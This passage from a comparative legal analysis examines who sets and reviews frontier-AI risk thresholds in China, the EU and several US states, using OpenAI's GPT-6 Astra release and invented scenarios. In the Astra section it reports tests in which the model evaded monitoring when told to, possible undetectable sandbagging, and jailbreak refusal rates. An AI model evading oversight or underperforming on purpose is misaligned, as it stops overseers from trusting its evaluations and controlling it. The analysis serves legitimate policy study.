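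Updates are harder to supervise. The standard requires providers to have a process for repeating their own assessment after "important" updates, but it does not define "important", so the provider first decides which updates qualify. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing information of only one service, although more than 1,100 were already on the register. Many providers must have changed their models during those two months, but presumably they either did not think the changes affected their filings or did not report them.

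In the introduction to its translation, CSET also questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Whether filing is a licence

Chinese law suggests that filing is not a licence. The Interim Measures use the term "filing" and require an administrative permit only where another law or administrative regulation does. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a national department also cannot create a permit through its own departmental rules, such as the Interim Measures. The deadline for the algorithm filing falls after the service has started, which would make little sense if the provider needed permission to start.

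Academics disagree about the legal nature of algorithm filing. Liu (2025) argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the law should treat it as a factual administrative act, in which the authority records information without granting a right.

For the generative AI filing, by contrast, the Guangzhou guide describes the provincial office's role as examination and approval (*shenpi*). The office tests the service, the CAC reviews it again, and either can send the provider back to make changes. The provider receives a filing number only if the service passes, and a company that launches without one risks an order to suspend its service.

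The generative AI filing is therefore a licence in practice, though the law does not call it one. The algorithm filing is much closer to a record. Registration falls between the two, because the local office decides whether to register the application but relies on the earlier review of its underlying model.

### Filing numbers and refusals

The register has grown quickly. It contained only 64 services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in *China Daily*. In 2026 it grew by almost 500 more in ten months:

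| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are running totals. The end-of-2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the October figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures in between are taken or derived from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), a separate Digital Policy Alert entry on the February totals, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

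Registrations grew faster than filings later in the year. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications, while the CAC completed 133 filings. As more applications share the same filed models, a mistake in reviewing one model can affect more applications.

The CAC completed more than two filings a day during those months, so it probably relies heavily on the provincial offices' work and on standard tests. A detailed investigation of each model, like those the European Commission can carry out, would take much longer.

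The notices list only the successful services. They don't give the number of applicants or refusals, or the reasons for refusal, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate or tell whether officials treat similar services alike. Liu criticises algorithm filing for lacking a disclosure mechanism, and the criticism applies at least as well to this review, which can prevent a launch.

A refused provider can normally correct the problem and apply again. The Interim Measures do not set out an appeal process, but under China's general administrative law, a provider might request official reconsideration within 60 days or sue within six months. If the national CAC made the decision, the request would also go to the CAC.

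Even this recourse depends partly on how a court views filing. If the court accepted that filing only records information, it could find that a refusal had not affected the provider's rights and decline to hear the case. The provider would answer that it could not launch without a filing number. The provider would also have a commercial reason to fix the model instead of suing, because it needs the same authority to approve its next service.

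### Ethics review inside the institution

In spring 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued separate measures on the ethics review of AI research and development, which can apply before a service reaches the public. The measures cover activities in China that may pose ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, public order, or life and health. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains a full English translation.

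A university or company must set up an ethics committee to review its own work first, with experts in fields such as AI, ethics and law. The project leader applies to the committee for review. If the institution has no suitable committee, it can use an outside service centre. At least five members must attend an ordinary review meeting, where they consider, among other things, whether users can control the system and whether its risks are reasonable compared with its benefits.

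The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. The applicant then has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it makes a new decision within seven working days.

Some activities also need a second review by outside experts. The current list has three types:

- developing systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
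- developing algorithms, applications or systems that can influence public opinion, social mobilisation or social consciousness
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

For these activities, local authorities or the responsible national departments organise experts to check the committee's opinion. The committee then makes the final decision "based on" the experts' conclusions, which suggests that it must follow them, although the decision is formally its own. The committee must normally recheck the activity at least every six months, and it can suspend or end a project.

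The measures allow an exemption from outside expert review if a regulatory process, such as generative AI filing, already makes ethics a condition of approval or part of its supervision. The CAC's review may therefore replace the experts' review in many cases, even though the second type on the list seems to cover every major public chatbot.

The third type is the closest thing to a dangerous-capability threshold in a binding Chinese rule. But it depends on what the developer builds the system for, and the list gives no test or score. A developer of a general coding model could argue that it was not building a system for dangerous situations, even if the model proved very good at hacking.

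### Services that imitate people

Another set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI companions and other services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, work assistants and ordinary question-and-answer services. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office in any of five situations:

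- it is about to launch the service or add such a feature to an existing one
- new technology significantly changes the service
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- there are security risks that may affect national security or the public interest
- the CAC requires an assessment for another reason

China's user thresholds are easy to apply. If a companion app grows from 80,000 to 105,000 monthly users, its provider must carry out another assessment, even if the model has not changed. This requirement applies automatically, whereas in the EU a model's reach can help the European Commission justify designating it.

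The provider still judges first whether its service offers "ongoing emotional interaction" and whether its safeguards are good enough. Its assessment report must cover matters such as how the provider recognises users in crisis, how long people use the service and how the provider protects children. The provincial office reviews these reports in writing each year. If a provider has not carried out an assessment, officials can order one and inspect the provider's premises.

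App stores must also verify that a service has completed the required assessment and filing, and must act against apps that break the rules, for example by refusing to list them. This probably matters more to most companies than the fines, which are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The 133 services that completed generative AI filing in September and October included one that imitates a person.

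### Weapons and loss of control

China addresses the most severe AI dangers mainly in non-binding documents. TC260's 2024 technical document told providers to pay attention to long-term risks from AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself. It also warned that people might use generative AI to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for any of these abilities.

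The 2025 standard's list of 31 risks does not name weapons assistance or loss of control. An answer that explained how to make a nerve agent might count as endangering national security or as other illegal content. However, a provider could meet the standard without measuring how much its model would help someone trying to make a nerve agent. A model could also pass if it is capable of describing the procedure but refuses to.

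The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses these dangers in more detail. Chinese cybersecurity bodies published it in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It covers the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction and the possibility that AI could escape human control, and it proposes grading risks by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, is closer to the safety frameworks of American companies. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that a developer should not accept, including risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Under the framework, a developer should suspend development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line. The developer that adopts the framework would itself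 decide whether a model has crossed a red line, and the framework gives no authority the power to correct that decision.

If a Chinese company found that an internal model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its own ethics committee would probably be the first to decide what to do. The ethics measures could cover the work because it poses a risk to life and health, but they might not require outside experts, because the work doesn't clearly fit any of the three listed types.

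If the company wanted to offer the model to the public, the provincial office or the CAC could refuse the filing. But they would have to notice the danger first, and the standard does not require the test that would reveal it.

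## The same model under each law

In September 2026, OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached the highest risk level in its safety framework, and released it with restrictions. The case shows what SB 53 and the EU AI Act require when a developer itself reports a high risk. The law matters more in two invented cases. In one, a dangerous model is too small for most of the laws to cover. In the other, a developer finds less risk in its model than a regulator does.

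### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, the first to receive that rating. Two days later, it released Astra to business users in its Daybreak programme, with a version for paying ChatGPT subscribers to follow (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

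OpenAI made all the main decisions. It wrote the threshold in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, determined whether the model had crossed it, and chose the restrictions. Both versions block the most advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to offer first to a small group of testers and then to more people working on defence. OpenAI also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

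OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra is easier to believe than a finding of low risk would have been, because it brought delays and restrictions that went against the company's commercial interest. But OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and that judgement allowed the release.

The evidence for the second judgement was mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had other filters to back up the refusals. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report published with the model, describes tests in which Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitoring when told to. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming on tests. The company weighed these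 results itself, and the law did not require anyone else to agree.

#### What SB 53 required

SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its published framework, to publish summaries of its risk assessments by release, and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It did not forbid releasing a Critical model. These duties apply if Astra's training used more than 10^26 operations, which is likely for OpenAI's most capable model.

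To comply with SB 53, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on 28 May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not include the Critical threshold. The document is also the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It sets three risk tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation but describes no tiers for it. Tier 3 for cyber offence has almost the same wording as Critical, so a model that meets one definition should meet the other.

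OpenAI did not publish a tier for Astra in any category. The Midas Project, which had also complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 through omissions of this kind (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

The complaint is weakest on cyber offence, where a reader can work out the tier from the Critical rating, and stronger on loss of control. SB 53 treats a model's evasion of its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and requires a summary of the assessments a company conducts under its framework. The system card discusses at length whether Astra stays within its limits, but gives no overall rating for loss of control.

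OpenAI could answer that it promised in its framework to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and that it described most of the loss-of-control tiers there as exploratory. If a court accepted this, OpenAI would have considerable freedom to decide when its tiers applied. Harmful manipulation probably matters less in California, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

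#### What the EU Act required

In the EU, OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI Ireland is the provider of its models. If Astra's training used more than 10^25 operations, the subsidiary had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the training would exceed that limit. Under the Code of Practice, it also had to explain to the AI Office, normally by release, why it considered the risk acceptable. The Code also required it to use independent external evaluators unless an exception applied.

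The Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation as well as the other three risks. OpenAI's public document has none for manipulation, which would be a problem if the full version it gives the AI Office also lacked them. In the public document, OpenAI also says only that it "may" seek outside input, which is weaker than the Code's requirement, but the full version may contain a stronger commitment.

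OpenAI did not need the Commission's approval to release the model. Constantin reports that the Commission can evaluate a model only once the model is on the market, which would have ruled out a compulsory test in the weeks after 7 August. The Commission could have ordered interim measures sooner, but only if the case was urgent and OpenAI appeared to have broken the Act.

#### Who reviewed the judgement

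Two governments are known to have examined Astra before its release, but neither had the power to change OpenAI's rating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the Trump administration had reviewed it voluntarily. According to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, the review scheme may give officials up to 30 days' access to a model, and the White House does not intend to publish the scheme's terms. Constantin reports that the scheme expressly disclaims preclearance, or official permission to release a model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had requested no changes. This is the company's account, and it leaves unclear whether officials tested the Critical rating or the safeguards.

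The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how easily someone could monitor Astra's reasoning. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. According to the OpenAI system card, AISI made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall.

By early December, no regulator with powers under the EU or state laws was publicly known to have reviewed OpenAI's judgement of Astra. California's November lawsuit concerned the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in that attack.

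#### What New York and Illinois would have added

New York's law was not yet in force and Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so their effect on this release is hypothetical. New York's law would have required OpenAI to register and to describe in detail how it handled its thresholds. The state's new office, DIGIT, could also have adopted a rule requiring developers to publish the tier for each risk, which would have settled much of the dispute with the Midas Project.

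In Illinois, an auditor would have had to decide whether the missing tiers were a material deviation from OpenAI's framework. The auditor could have read the unredacted documents to find out whether OpenAI had assigned tiers without publishing them. But the auditor would not have decided whether Astra was Critical or whether its safeguards were good enough.

### A dangerous model below the compute thresholds

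Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^24 operations. It tests the model's biological capability in a laboratory trial where novices attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous procedure. Of the 30 novices who use the model, 18 complete the substitute, compared with 6 of the 30 who work without it. The company wants to sell the model in the EU and the United States and to offer it as a public chatbot in China.

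**European Union.** The company acts first by estimating its compute. The estimate is below 10^25 operations, so under the Commission's guidelines the company does not have to notify the Commission or disclose the trial. It must keep counting its compute, and would have to notify the Commission if it planned more than 2 × 10^24 operations of further training.

The Commission would have to act next, but it must first learn about the model. An employee might report the trial, or the scientific panel might send an alert. To designate the model, the Commission would have to use the Annex XIII criteria to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those that put a model in the systemic-risk class. The trial would be strong evidence about biology. But if the model were ordinary at everything else, the company could argue that one exceptional ability did not make it comparable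 with the most advanced models.

The Commission might struggle to gather better evidence, because it has the power to test models for systemic risk only if they are already in the class. It could test an unclassified model to check compliance with the general duties, but those duties do not include measuring biological risk. Read literally, the Act may therefore require the Commission to designate the model before running the test that would best justify the designation.

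Once the Commission informs the company of a designation, the company must evaluate the model and mitigate its systemic risks. It can challenge the designation in court or, later, ask the Commission to reassess it. If the Commission does not designate the model, the company can sell it but must still meet the general duties, such as keeping technical documentation.

**California, New York and Illinois.** The model would need 12.5 times as much compute to count as a frontier model in any of the three states. The safety duties apply only to frontier models, so the company does not have to publish a framework for this model, report the trial or hire an auditor, even if the company has high revenue or has trained a larger model.

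No state official can extend these laws to the model, however strong the evidence. If the company does nothing, it breaks none of the three laws. A state could still sue under older consumer-protection laws if the company had advertised the model as harmless, but it would be harder to challenge the company for saying nothing about the trial.

**China.** Before offering a general-purpose chatbot to the public, the company would have to assess it against the national standard and get it through review by the provincial cyberspace office and the CAC, the national regulator. These requirements don't depend on compute.

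The company would have to pass the content and refusal tests, but would not have to show how much the model helped novices in a laboratory. The chatbot could therefore receive a filing number if it refused the dangerous questions, unless officials recognised the danger themselves. If the company launched without filing, officials could order it to suspend the chatbot.

If the company used the model only for its own research, its ethics committee might be the only body to review the work.

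### A regulator that disagrees with the developer

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earns €4 billion a year, and offers a public chatbot in China. The company and its model are above the scope thresholds in the EU and all three US states.

The company's framework sets a biological risk threshold at 80 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The model answers 68 percent of the questions correctly, refuses 20 percent and gets the rest wrong. The company announces that the model is below the threshold. A regulator argues that the refusals should count as correct answers because a determined user could get around them. That would raise the score to 88 percent and put the model above the threshold.

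OpenAI's system card for Astra reports two scores on one multiple-choice test of biological knowledge. Astra scored 63 percent, below the expert baseline of 80 percent, or 90 percent if refusals count as correct answers. It scored above the indicative thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High biological level, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The invented company uses only the lower score, which does not count refusals as correct.

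**European Union.** The company must give its report to the AI Office, and the report should explain the result. The AI Office can formally request the full test records and ask how the company scored refusals. The company risks a fine if it does not answer.

If the answer is inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself. Suppose its experts fine-tune the model to stop refusing and record 84 percent. To require stronger safeguards, the Commission would have to show that the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The company could reply that it has not published the weights, so ordinary users cannot fine-tune the model. The Commission's case would be much stronger if its experts could also get the answers through a normal customer account.

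If the Commission still required stronger safeguards, the company would have to comply or risk a fine of up to €120 million, 3 percent of its turnover. It could challenge the measure in court. If the Commission did nothing, the company's finding would stand and it could keep selling the model.

**California.** The Office of Emergency Services might disagree with the finding but could not change it. The Attorney General could sue, and the result would depend heavily on the wording of the company's framework. The company could face a penalty for breaking its framework if it had promised there to count refusals as correct answers, but it would have a good defence if the framework mentioned only "a score of 80 percent".

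The Attorney General could also argue that the announcement was misleading because it left out the refusals. The company would then have to defend the statement as honest and reasonable, and OpenAI's practice of reporting both scores might count against the company. A judgment for the state under SB 53 would penalize the company for the statement but would not replace its finding, which would also stand if the Attorney General did nothing.

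**New York.** From January 2027, DIGIT could seek more information and refer the case to the state's Attorney General. It could also adopt a rule requiring every developer to report how it scores refusals. The company would then have to disclose its method but could keep using it. To obtain a penalty, the Attorney General would have to prove much the same breach as in California. If neither office acted, the company could keep relying on its own score.

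**Illinois.** From 2028, the company would have to hire an auditor even if no official had raised a concern. The auditor would compare the scoring with the framework and have to report any material deviation. If the framework did not mention refusals, there might be no deviation to report. The Attorney General could use an unfavourable report in a lawsuit, but the report would not change the score. The company would risk a penalty if it did not commission an audit.

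**China.** The company's threshold of 80 percent would have no formal role in the filing. Officials would ask whether the chatbot met the national standard and passed their own tests. They could reject it without first taking the company to court, and the company would then have to change the service or persuade them that it was acceptable. Until then it would have no filing number and could not safely launch.

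The company could resubmit the service or try to challenge the refusal. If officials did nothing with a new application, the company would still have no filing number. A chatbot that was already online would stay online unless officials acted.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, companies first assess their own systems. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines "high-impact AI" by its potential effects and its use in areas such as energy, health care, hiring and loans. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the operator must decide before deployment whether its system qualifies, and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to assess it. The Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree gave the ministry 30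 days to answer, and Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the government would finalise the decree largely as drafted. Separate safety duties use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Cooley describes compute alone as sufficient, but the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* also lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, so a large training run may not be enough. The ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, but fines reach only 30 million won (about $21,000), and the ministry is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least the first year. The invented biology model would fall below the compute threshold, and its dangerous ability would not make it high-impact unless someone used the model in one of the listed areas.

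### The laws side by side

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope threshold? | The EU legislature | The state legislature | The state legislature | The state legislature | National regulators, through a broad test of influence on the public |
| Who sets the risk threshold? | The provider, within the Code's requirements if it has signed | The developer | The developer | The developer | National standard-setters, mainly for forbidden content |
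| Who makes the determination? | The provider | The developer | The developer | The developer | The provider first, then the provincial office and the CAC |
| Who can override it? | The Commission, by designating a model or requiring safeguards or withdrawal | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | The provincial office or the CAC, by refusing the filing |
| Who can move the line? | The Commission for scope, unless Parliament or the Council objects; the provider for its risk tiers | The legislature for scope; the developer for risk | The legislature for scope; the developer for risk | The legislature for scope; the developer for risk | National regulators and standard-setters |
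| Who bears the burden of proof? | The provider to escape the presumption above 10^25; the Commission to designate a model below it or require safeguards | The Attorney General, for a breach | The Attorney General, for a breach | The Attorney General, for a breach | The provider, to obtain a filing number |
| What review is available? | EU courts; reassessment of some designations after six months | State courts, if the Attorney General sues | State courts, if the Attorney General sues | State courts, if the Attorney General sues; annual compliance audits from 2028 | Resubmission; possibly administrative reconsideration or a lawsuit |

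All five laws rely on the company to assess its own model first. None of them specifies how much biological or cyber capability makes a model too dangerous to release.

The laws differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays in the systemic-risk class until the Commission accepts an argument for removing it, but the provider can still release it on the basis of its own risk assessment. In the three states, the developer's risk finding stands unless the developer changes it. A successful lawsuit can lead to a penalty for a breach, but it does not replace the finding. In China, a new public chatbot that needs a filing cannot safely launch until officials approve it. A shortage of expert staff would therefore tend to delay launches in China, while in the EU and the three states it would leave more of the developers' judgements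 unchecked.
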